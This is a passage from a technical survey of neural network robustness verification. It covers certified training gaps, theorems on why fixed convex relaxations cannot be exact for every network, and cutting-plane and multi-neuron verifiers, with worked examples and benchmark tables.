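### Current gaps after certified training

Recent training methods mix two goals. Melis and colleagues start with a "teacher" network trained on PGD attacks. They then train a second network, the student, on a weighted sum of two losses. One rewards it for matching the teacher's predictions when under attack, and the other is the IBP loss. They verify the student with α,β-CROWN and also attack it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Their results for students on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, are:

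| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Upper limit from AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

The underestimate can't be larger than the gap, so it is at most 3.31 points in these five cases. By comparison, the best LP underestimated robustness by at least 27 points on the PGD-trained network of 2019. Both the training and the verifier have changed since then, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to each.

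The size of the underestimate depends heavily on how the network was trained. The CIFAR-10 teacher for ε = 2/255 withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of the images, more than its student did. But α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues list the teacher's verified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample. If a network's verified accuracy were 20%, the verifier would still fail to certify any of ten random images about one time in nine. Even so, the underestimate for the teacher could be tens of points, compared with at most 3.31 points for the student under the same verifier.

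The small gaps came with lower accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 student's standard accuracy was almost 20 points below its teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 5 points lower. The exception was MNIST, where the student at ε = 0.3 lost less than a point of standard accuracy and did slightly better than its teacher under attack.

The CIFAR-10 gap is smaller at the larger ε, although slack normally grows with ε. The two gaps come from different networks, each trained for its own radius. Mao and colleagues found in *CTBENCH* that networks trained for larger radii have interval bounds much closer to the exact ones.

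One network can be more robust than another even though the verifier leaves more of its robustness unproven. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the IBP network in *CTBENCH* had a verified accuracy of 55.99% and an upper limit of 56.10%, a gap of 0.11 points. A network trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes PGD and IBP losses, had a gap of 3.28 points, but its verified accuracy was 64.41%.

Melis and colleagues examined this trade-off on TinyImageNet by varying the weight of the IBP loss between 0.05 and 0.0005. As they reduced it, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack increased. Verified accuracy also increased at first, then fell sharply. Reducing the weight slightly made the network more robust while keeping the bounds tight enough for verification, but when the weight was too low, the verifier could no longer prove the robustness.

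### Comparing defences

Verified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a difference between two defences may come from either. *CTBENCH* criticises published comparisons that copy results from earlier papers despite differences in verifiers and time limits. When Mao and colleagues retrained networks with each method, tuned them carefully and verified them all in the same way, the advantage of newer methods often shrank. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.15. Training and verification both changed, so it is unknown how much of this drop is due to the verifier.

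Using the same verifier does not fully solve the problem, because it may suit one network better than another. Melis and colleagues compared their method with CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions. Both methods used the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the order of the two depends on the measure:

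| Method | Verified accuracy | Upper limit from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's predictions | 65.20% | 68.38% |
| CC-Dist | 59.80% | 69.97% |

The two ranges for true robust accuracy overlap, so either network could be more robust. The prediction-matching network is clearly better for someone who needs a proof from this verifier, but that doesn't show it is more robust. CC-Dist may also have been at a disadvantage, since Melis and colleagues ran it with the settings they had chosen for their own method. Its originally published verified accuracy was 64.60%.

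Including networks without ReLUs can change the ranking again. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, which does not use ReLUs. Its design limits how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes methods based on such limits as the undisputed leaders in this setting, and leaves the setting out when assessing progress on ReLU networks.

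Two networks can be ranked by true robust accuracy only when their ranges do not overlap. This is the case for the IBP and MTL-IBP networks above, where at most 56.10% of the test images are robust for IBP and at least 64.41% are robust for MTL-IBP. The ranges for the PGD-trained teacher and its student overlap. The teacher ranks last by verified accuracy, at approximately zero, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.41%, which is above the student's upper limit of 68.39%.

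## Why no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network

A better constraint set can narrow the gaps measured in the previous section, but no convex relaxation chosen in advance is exact for every network. Salman and colleagues found this limit for relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Baader and colleagues showed that redesigning the network cannot always avoid it. Mao and colleagues proved that relaxations of whole layers, or of many layers together, also fail to be exact on some networks.

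### One best bound for all per-neuron relaxations

Verifiers relax a network in two ways. The primal approach, described so far, maximises the margin over a larger feasible set. The dual approach drops the network's equations as constraints and penalises candidate solutions in proportion to how far they violate them. Any choice of penalty weights gives a valid upper bound on the margin, and the verifier searches for the weights that give the lowest bound.

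The dual approach has the same error as the triangle relaxation, even when it starts from the exact ReLU equations. Salman and colleagues proved that, for the same neuron intervals, the best Lagrange multipliers for those equations give the same bound as the LP with triangles.

The dual bound is the same whether the calculation uses a ReLU's graph or the triangle around it, because the penalties are proportional to the constraint violations. Each neuron therefore contributes a linear function of its input z and output y, and the calculation maximises these contributions separately. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and the convex hull of the ReLU's graph is the triangle.

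The theorem also holds for other activations, such as the sigmoid and tanh, if the convex hull of their graphs replaces the triangle. A better solver or a new dual formulation can reach this bound faster but cannot tighten it.

Salman and colleagues list several methods the theorem does not cover, including semidefinite verifiers, branch and bound, and relaxations that combine a ReLU with the linear step before it. The relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues belongs to the last group, although the paper's title uses the term "single-neuron". Below, a single-neuron relaxation is one whose constraints on a ReLU involve only its input z and output y.

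### No network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds

The tightness of a relaxation depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Replacing a network with another that computes the same function might therefore make the bounds exact. Baader and colleagues investigated when this is possible. They call a relaxation precise on a network if its bounds are exact for every box of inputs, where a box gives each input its own interval.

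The triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for functions of one input. Take |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by 1, which gives an upper bound of 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1.

The results for one-input functions with finitely many linear pieces are:

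| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All such functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Precise on some network for each | Fails for some, such as \|x\| | Fails for some |
| Triangle | Precise on some network for each | Precise on some network for each | Left open |
| Multi-neuron | Precise on some network for each | Precise on some network for each | Precise on some network for each |

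Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation is not precise for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs. The triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, so no other single-neuron relaxation is precise for these networks either. The exact upper bound on a box is still easy to find by other means. The maximum never falls when an input rises, so running the network once at the top corner of the box, where both inputs are largest, gives the bound.

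The proof shrinks any candidate network to the one that earlier gave 1.5 instead of 1. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is therefore a small box in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that box, all the switching ReLUs bend at the same place, and Baader and colleagues show how to merge them, layer by layer, without loosening the triangle bounds. What remains has the form

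b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The only such expression that equals the maximum of x₁ and x₂ is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). On a box of side s centered on the line x₁ = x₂, the triangle relaxation's upper bound on this expression is too high by s/2. The original network's bound is no tighter, so it is not exact either.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

Multi-neuron constraints solve the problem for the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues asked whether such constraints could solve it for every network, given unlimited computing time. They studied P₁, the tightest relaxation that works on one layer at a time. For each layer, P₁ takes the set of inputs that the earlier constraints allow, pairs every input with the layer's true output, and allows the convex hull of these pairs. Linear and ReLU steps count as separate layers.

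P₁ is exact on any network with one hidden layer. The first linear step maps the box of inputs exactly to another convex set. The margin is a linear function of the ReLU outputs, so its maximum over their convex hull is the true maximum. But Soltanalian's hard verification problems also have one hidden layer, so computing P₁'s bounds must be NP-hard. P₁ is a theoretical limit on what layer-by-layer relaxations can achieve, and it takes too much computation for any verifier to use in general.

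Even P₁ can fail when there are two hidden layers. Mao and colleagues give an example whose inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

If both first-layer ReLUs are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The points (u₁, u₂) then fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only one ReLU is active, its output can reach 2 while the other stays at 0. This adds two line segments to the triangle, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

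The smallest value of f on this set is 1. In the region between the three corners, u₁ and u₂ are both at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On a spike, one coordinate is 0, and that coordinate alone contributes 1 to f.

The network reaches the tips of the spikes, (2, 0) and (0, 2), from the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) respectively. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f = 0, but the network never produces this point. The input halfway between the two inputs, (−1, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1.

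Constraints on the second hidden layer cannot remove (1, 1). P₁ builds them from the relaxed set of first-layer outputs, and they must allow the second layer's true output for every point in that set. The true output for (1, 1) is 0, so the lower bound from P₁ cannot exceed 0, although the real minimum is 1.

Suppose that f is the correct class's score and that the only other class always scores 0.5. The worst-case margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the input is robust. P₁ gives L = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and fails to certify it.

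The same construction works for every convex set of inputs bounded by flat sides, provided the set contains more than one point. For any number T, some network makes P₁'s bound wrong by at least T. Multiplying the weights of the last layer is enough to make the error large, but this only rescales the scores and doesn't change which inputs a verifier certifies. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the computed range of outputs can be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range, a ratio that rescaling doesn't affect.

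### Relaxing many layers together

The example works because P₁ passes on only the set of allowed values of (u₁, u₂). A relaxation that spans more layers can relate the inputs directly to later neurons. One that spans the whole network is exact because it uses the convex hull of all input-output pairs. Mao and colleagues write Pᵣ for the tightest relaxation whose constraints each span r consecutive layers.

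To make Pᵣ inexact, they insert identity layers, which copy their input unchanged. A ReLU layer can act as an identity layer here because u₁ and u₂ are never negative. The longer network computes the same function as the original.

The same problem arises when a relaxation's constraints can span 90% of a network's layers. The example network has five layers, which are a linear step, a ReLU step, a linear step, another ReLU step and a final linear step. Inserting 55 identity layers after the first ReLU step brings the total to 60. Each constraint can then span at most 54 layers, so none crosses the inserted block. Constraints that reach into the block from the left still allow (u₁, u₂) = (1, 1), and those that reach in from the right must allow an output of 0 at that point. The lower bound is therefore again no higher than 0.

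The same argument works for any fixed fraction below one, such as 99%, with a longer block. Mao and colleagues call this a hard threshold because a relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, while one that spans any smaller fixed fraction fails on some network.

Activations such as tanh change nearly every number, so their layers cannot act as identity layers. Mao and colleagues instead keep three points evenly spaced. For example, tanh maps −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.76, 0 and 0.76, and a linear step can stretch these back to −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the outer two points are reachable and the middle one is not. The middle point stays halfway between them through any number of layers, so a convex constraint that spans too few layers cannot remove it. This extends the result to the sigmoid, tanh and several similar functions.

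### What the theorem says about a given network

Once the share of layers that a relaxation's constraints may span is fixed, there is a network on which that relaxation is not exact. The network can depend on the relaxation, and a different relaxation may be exact on it. No single network makes every relaxation inexact, because a relaxation whose constraints span all of the network's layers is exact.

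The theorem allows a given relaxation to be exact on some networks. P₁, for example, is exact on all networks with one hidden layer and on some deeper ones. "Arbitrarily large" means that for each T, there is a network on which the relaxation's error is at least T. The error on any one network is still finite.

Verification is computationally hard, which makes it unlikely that any fast method is exact on every network, but a slow relaxation could still be. Mao and colleagues show that no relaxation of the kind they study is exact on every network, however much computing time is available. Their theorem does not directly cover semidefinite relaxations, because these can link all of a network's layers through one matrix of products.

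Papers on practical verifiers use "convex barrier" in a narrower sense. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a verifier that adds multi-neuron bounds for a small, heuristically chosen group of neurons, and says that these bounds bypass the barrier. They bypass the limit that Salman and colleagues found for single-neuron relaxations, but the limit of Mao and colleagues still applies.

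On a conference poster, Mao and colleagues write that their theorem discourages giving up efficiency for more precision than current methods have. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because fast and slow relaxations all fail on some network, and this alone is no reason to prefer the fast ones. The choice depends on how many more inputs the slower relaxation certifies on the networks people want to verify, which the theorem doesn't address.

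### Exact bounds by rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any ReLU network and any one set of inputs, there is an equivalent network on which P₁ is exact. Let m and n be the smallest and largest outputs of the original network on this set. The new network takes the original output y and computes

m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n)

This leaves any y between m and n unchanged, so the network's real outputs stay the same. It raises values below m to m and lowers values above n to n. P₁ handles the two new ReLUs together, so it preserves the constraint that their difference lies between 0 and n − m. The bounds on the new output are therefore exactly m and n, however loose the bounds on y are.

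In the example above, m = 1 and n = 2. P₁ still allows f = 0, but the added layers turn this 0 into 1, the correct minimum.

The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. The construction is not a practical algorithm, because it requires m and n, the numbers that the verifier is trying to compute.

The paper's overview and the poster informally describe a different rewriting, which copies the inputs into every layer. Copying alone doesn't work on the example. The copied inputs at the two spike tips are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the convex hull also contains the point with u = (1, 1) and copied inputs (−1, 0). The later layers don't use the copies, so they again output 0. The full proof uses m and n as described above. Mao and colleagues have formalised all the paper's results and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the theorem does not depend on the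 informal description.

They present the rewriting as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot match, and cite the impossibility result for the maximum. But that result requires exact bounds on every box, while the rewriting provides them for one set of inputs. For one set, even interval arithmetic can be exact if the new network nests the two ReLUs:

n − max(0, n − m − max(0, y − m))

The inner ReLU removes values below m, and the outer one removes values above n. Baader and colleagues use the same nesting to build step functions with exact interval bounds.

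The maximum of two inputs separates P₁ from the triangle relaxation more clearly. The network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) computes it with one hidden layer, so P₁ is exact on every box without any rewriting, but no network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box.

### Exact bounds by dividing the inputs

A verifier can also split the input set into parts, bound each part separately and keep the worst result. Mao and colleagues prove that P₁ gives exact bounds if each part is convex and stays convex after every layer, since taking the convex hull then adds no unreachable points.

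In the example, one can cut the square along the two lines where a first-layer ReLU switches. This produces four parts:

| Active first-layer ReLUs | Possible values of (u₁, u₂) | Lower bound on f from P₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the first | The line from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 1 |
| Only the second | The line from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1 |
| Neither | The point (0, 0) | 2 |

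The smallest of the four bounds is 1, the exact minimum. The point (1, 1) no longer loosens the bound because the two spike tips are in different parts.

The number of parts needed depends on the relaxation, and interval arithmetic may never become exact, however finely one divides the inputs. Consider x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which equals max(x₁, x₂), on the unit square. Any division into finitely many parts leaves a box at the top corner, where x₁ runs from p to 1 and x₂ from q to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the output there by 1 + (1 − p), which is above the true maximum of 1 for every p below 1. A verifier can still prove that the output stays below 1.2 once p is above 0.8, because certification doesn't require an exact bound.

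Mao and colleagues compare how many parts P₁ and single-neuron relaxations need, in the worst case, for exact bounds when branch and bound splits on unstable neurons. P₁ never needs more. Once every neuron in a part is stable, the network is linear there and P₁ is exact, so splitting with P₁ can always stop at that point and may be able to stop earlier. According to the poster, P₁ needs strictly fewer parts, but the proposition in the paper is only that it needs no more. The two numbers are equal, for instance, when a network has no unstable neurons, because both relaxations then need only one part.

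For some networks the difference is large. The network from earlier that finds the largest of d numbers has d − 1 unstable ReLUs. Splitting on one of them leaves two problems, each of finding the largest of d − 1 numbers. The triangle relaxation is not exact on these either, so the splitting continues until there are 2^(d−1) parts. With 11 inputs, the triangle relaxation needs 1,024 parts, while P₁ is exact on the undivided cube.

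Mao and colleagues note on the poster that using fewer parts does not necessarily save time, because each part takes longer to bound with multi-neuron constraints. For the maximum function, the number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of inputs, so the total time falls exponentially. The theorem does not guarantee this saving for other networks.

### Worst-case networks and trained networks

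Mao and colleagues constructed their networks to make the relaxations fail. In the example, the last layers have their lowest value at the point that the first layer cannot reach, and training is unlikely to produce a block of 55 identity layers. The theorem applies to the network as written, so a verifier could also delete such a block before starting its analysis. The proofs therefore don't show how often P₁, or a relaxation that spans several layers, would fail on trained networks.

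This failure can also occur in networks that were not designed to produce it. A layer with unstable ReLUs usually has a non-convex set of possible outputs, so the convex hull of that set contains unreachable points. The bound is too loose whenever the later layers give a wrong class a larger lead at one of these points than at any reachable point. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, whereas certified training penalises it.

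Salman and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation for single-neuron relaxations. The gaps were small in networks trained on the LP-based bound and larger in networks with random weights, even though those weights weren't chosen to make verification hard.

One of their networks also helps to separate the two limits. It has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1. The best LP certified 39.86% of the test images, while the mixed-integer solver certified 69.19%. The LP therefore missed at least 29 points of robust accuracy on a network where P₁ would be exact. This gap comes entirely from treating neurons separately, so the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not explain any of it. Multi-neuron constraints could in principle close the gap, but the complete set for 500 neurons may be far too large to compute.

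A verifier does not need the complete set to certify one input. For a single network and a single box of inputs, finitely many linear inequalities describe the convex hull of all input-output pairs, and a few of them may be enough to bring L below zero. The theorem applies only to constraint sets that a designer fixes before seeing the network, so a verifier can still search for those few inequalities as needed for each query.

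## Adding linear constraints when the bound needs them

A verifier can look for useful inequalities with a cutting-plane loop. A cutting plane, or cut, is a valid linear inequality that excludes a point the relaxation allows. The loop starts from a small constraint set and uses each solution to choose the next inequality:

1. Solve the LP with the current constraints, such as the triangles. The solver returns the bound L and a point where the relaxation reaches it, which consists of a value for every input and every neuron.
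2. If L is below zero, stop, because the wrong class can never overtake the right one.
3. Otherwise, search a family of valid inequalities for one that this point violates.
4. If the search finds one, add it and return to step 1. If it finds none, or if L has hardly moved in recent rounds, stop without a verdict.

Adding an inequality can lower L only if the current maximizing point violates it. If the point satisfies the inequality, it remains feasible and the maximum stays the same. A violated inequality removes the point, but L falls only if no remaining feasible point reaches the same value.

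The loop needs a family of inequalities that all hold for the real network, and a fast way to search that family. Cuts can also come from integer-programming solvers or from the cases of a branch-and-bound search.

### The family for one ReLU

The best-known family of linear constraints is the one Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived for a single ReLU, y = max(0, z), where z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and each xᵢ has its own range. The xᵢ may be pixels or the outputs of earlier neurons.

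The formula is easier to read after rescaling. Let tᵢ run from 0 to 1 over the range of xᵢ, with tᵢ = 0 at the end where wᵢxᵢ is smallest and tᵢ = 1 at the end where it is largest. Let cᵢ be the width of the range times |wᵢ|, which is the most that input i can change z. Let u be the value of z when every tᵢ is 1. For a set I of inputs, define

R(I) = u − (sum of cᵢ over I)

This is the value of z when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. The family has one inequality for every set I and further input h such that R(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h joins the set:

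y ≤ (sum of cᵢtᵢ over I) + R(I) · tₕ

The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds whenever the ReLU outputs 0. When it outputs z, raising any input outside I other than h increases z without changing the right-hand side, so it is enough to check the case where those inputs all equal 1. Then z equals the sum of cᵢtᵢ over I, plus R(I) − cₕ(1 − tₕ). Since cₕ is larger than R(I), z is at most the right-hand side.

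A ReLU with n inputs can have up to ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) of these inequalities. The maximum is 1,260 for 10 inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100, which is too many for any verifier to list.

### Finding the most violated inequality

Fortunately, a short routine finds the most violated member of the family at any given point:

1. Sort the inputs by tᵢ, smallest first.
2. Start with an empty set I and add inputs in this order for as long as R(I) stays at or above 0.
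3. Take the first input that would make R(I) negative as h.
4. Compare y with the right-hand side of the resulting inequality. If y is larger, this is the most violated inequality. If not, the point satisfies the whole family.

The routine works because choosing I and h is like buying u units from n sellers. Seller i has cᵢ units at a price of tᵢ each, and the right-hand side of the inequality is the total cost. Buying from the cheapest sellers first minimizes this cost, and only the last purchase, from h, may be partial. Sorting the sellers by price takes time proportional to n log n, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a weighted-median algorithm can replace the sort and reduce the time to proportional to n.

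In the earlier example, a ReLU adds 50 of its inputs and subtracts another 50, all between 0 and 1. When every input is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows 25. This ReLU has about 10²⁹ inequalities, but adding one of them removes the entire error at this point. The subtracted inputs all have tᵢ = 0, so the routine puts exactly those 50 into I. The resulting inequality bounds y by the sum of 1 − xᵢ over the subtracted inputs, which is 0 when every input is 1.

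### One round on the larger of two numbers

In the earlier example, f = x₂ + r with r = max(0, x₁ − x₂), both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the right class always scores 1.2. The LP with the triangle returns f = 1.5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and r = 0.5, so L = 0.3.

Here t₁ = x₁ and t₂ = 1 − x₂, because the ReLU's input falls as x₂ rises. Both c₁ and c₂ are 1, and u = 1. At the LP's solution t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0, so the routine starts with the second input. Adding it to I lowers R from 1 to 0, which is allowed. Adding the first input as well would lower R to −1, so the first input is h. Since R(I) = 0, the term for h vanishes and the inequality is

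r ≤ 1 − x₂

At the solution, the right-hand side is 0 and r is 0.5, so the solution violates the inequality by 0.5. With this cut, f is at most 1, L falls to −0.2, and the loop stops after one round. The only other inequality in the family, r ≤ x₁, is never added to the LP.

### Two verifiers built on these cuts

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the family in two verifiers in 2020. One of them, OptC2V (short for "Cut-to-Verify"), runs the loop with an LP solver. It bounds the neurons one at a time. For each bound, it solves the triangle LP and then does three rounds of cuts, adding the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron in every round. The cuts therefore tighten the intervals inside the network as well as the final margin.

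FastC2V uses bound propagation, which keeps only one upper and one lower linear bound per neuron. A first pass produces a bound and the input where it occurs, and a forward pass then calculates the corresponding neuron values. The search routine uses these values to find the most violated inequality for each neuron. FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper bound with this inequality and repeats the propagation. On the example above, this also lowers the bound on f from 1.5 to 1, without an LP solver.

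Unlike adding an inequality, replacing one can make a bound worse. For |x₁ − x₂| = 2r − x₁ + x₂, the upper edge of the triangle gives the exact maximum of 1, but replacing it with r ≤ 1 − x₂ gives 2. FastC2V therefore keeps the better of its two bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used a single replacement pass because further passes did not improve the results.

They tested both verifiers on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, excluding misclassified images. The table gives the number of images certified. DeepPoly is the starting point for FastC2V. The LP column uses triangles and tightens every interval with its own linear programs, so it shows the best possible result when each activation is relaxed separately.

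| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP | OptC2V | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
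| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD training | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

On the first network, cuts raised the number of certified images from 201 to 429, so at least 228 of the LP's failures were false negatives. Up to 413 of the images still uncertified may also be robust, since PGD found no adversarial example for 842 images in total. The gain was much smaller for the network with certified training, where the LP had already certified 743 of at most 831 robust images.

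FastC2V certified more images than the LP on six of the seven networks and was much faster. Using one well-chosen inequality per neuron was thus often more effective than using the complete triangle. On the 9 × 200 network, FastC2V averaged 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the LP and 58 minutes for OptC2V. Across the seven networks, OptC2V took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the LP.

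For the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set weights below 10⁻⁵ to zero for the two LP-based methods. Strictly speaking, the certificates from those two methods apply to slightly different networks from the originals.

### Keeping only a few dual variables

OptC2V was slow mainly because it solved linear programs repeatedly. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, avoided this by working with the dual problem, in which each constraint has a penalty weight and any non-negative weights give a valid bound. The full family of constraints would need exponentially many weights, so their solver stores only a small "active set" of them and sets the rest to zero. Setting a weight to zero is equivalent to leaving out its constraint, so the bound remains valid.

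The solver begins with the triangle constraints and improves their weights by 500 gradient steps. It then alternates between two operations:

- It finds the neuron values that maximise the penalised problem for the current weights, searches for the most violated inequalities at those values, and adds them to the active set.
- It takes further gradient steps on all the weights in the active set.

In the main experiments, the method added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps. The search uses an equivalent form of the family by Ross Anderson and colleagues (a different group from Anderson, Ma and colleagues above). This form keeps the relaxed 0-or-1 switch a as a variable and needs no sorting, because input i belongs in I exactly when tᵢ is at most a.

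This differs slightly from the cutting-plane loop. Even with the best possible weights, the values that maximise the penalised problem need not solve the LP, so there is no reason to wait for convergence before adding inequalities. The solver can also stop after any step and report its current upper bound. In contrast, the margin at a feasible point of the LP may not be an upper bound, because it can be below the LP's maximum.

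De Palma and colleagues compared their active-set solver with Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs. They gave Gurobi the triangle constraints and then one cut per neuron. After 600 steps, the active-set solver had better bounds on average, in about a twentieth of the time. After 1,650 steps, its bounds were clearly tighter still, and it remained faster than Gurobi. Part of the speed came from hardware, since the active-set solver ran on a graphics processor and Gurobi on four processor threads. But when they ran their solver on four threads too, it still produced better bounds in less time.

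The choice of inequalities mattered a great deal. When De Palma and colleagues picked them at random from the same family, the bounds were only marginally better than those of the triangle relaxation. Adding inequalities every 300 or 600 steps instead of every 450 had little effect.

On an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the solver needed 2,500 steps instead of 600 to reach the same relative improvement over Gurobi's bounds. The cuts also tightened the triangle's bounds less on this network, which agrees with Salman and colleagues' finding that the triangle is already fairly tight on networks trained with an LP-based bound.

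De Palma and colleagues then used the solver inside branch and bound on 100 queries for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The networks were robust on every query, so each timeout at the one-hour limit was a false negative.

| Bounding method | Timeouts: base, wide, deep network | Average seconds: base, wide, deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, dual solver | 19%, 12%, 4% | 827, 534, 253 |
| Active set | 7%, 3%, 2% | 422, 170, 227 |
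| Gurobi, triangle and then one cut per neuron | 14%, 10%, 3% | 1,191, 1,273, 705 |

The tighter bounds reduced the average number of cases on the base network from about 68,600 to 9,500. Gurobi's cuts reduced it further, to about 2,000, but each case took so long that the average time went up. ERAN, a verification toolbox from ETH Zurich, had fewer timeouts than the active-set solver on two of the three networks (5% and 0%) but not on the wide one (9%), and it was slower on most queries.

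### When cuts for single ReLUs are not enough

The cuts above relate one ReLU to its inputs, but a proof may depend on a relation between two ReLUs. For the earlier pair r = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and s = max(0, x₂ − x₁), the difference r − s always equals x₁ − x₂. If the wrong class's score is r − s and the right class's score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, the margin is −0.2 for every input.

The triangles give L = 0.3, and the LP attains this value at every point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ with r = 0.5 and s = 0. If the solver returns the corner (1, 1), the search adds r ≤ 1 − x₂. If the solver then returns (0, 0), the search adds r ≤ x₁. L stays at 0.3 because the centre (0.5, 0.5), with r = 0.5 and s = 0, satisfies both cuts. This point also satisfies every other inequality in the families for r and s, so the loop ends without a verdict, even though the input is robust.

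The missing constraint is r − s = x₁ − x₂. Singh and colleagues introduced a general way to compute such joint constraints in 2019, called k-ReLU, and used it in a verifier named kPoly. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the method as approximating several activations together instead of separately. For a group of k ReLUs in the same layer, it works as follows:

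1. Bound the inputs z₁ to zₖ of the group together. The method bounds each input and every sum or difference of several inputs, which takes 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. For two neurons, these are upper and lower limits on z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂.
2. Split this region according to the sign of each input. Every ReLU is linear in each of the resulting parts, of which there are at most 2ᵏ.
3. Compute the convex hull of all the parts in the space of the group's inputs and outputs.
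4. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to the LP.

In the example, z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, so the first step gives z₁ + z₂ = 0. The region is a line segment, and splitting it at 0 leaves two pieces whose corners are (z₁, z₂, r, s) = (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 1). All three corners satisfy r − s = z₁, so every point of their convex hull does too. Adding this equation lowers L to −0.2.

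Neither kind of constraint is stronger on every network. In the comparison by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, including the small convolutional MNIST network (436 to 347), and kPoly certified more on the other two (441 to 429 and 399 to 398). They suggest combining the two approaches, since kPoly uses relations between neurons in the same layer, which OptC2V does not use. Baader and colleagues count both as multi-neuron relaxations because each single-ReLU cut involves several inputs jointly.

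### Choosing groups of neurons

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, far too many to compute an exact convex hull for each. kPoly divides the neurons of a layer into sets of at most five and forms groups of up to three within each set. With 20 sets of five, this covers 200 of the 161,700 triples and leaves out any relation between neurons in different sets.

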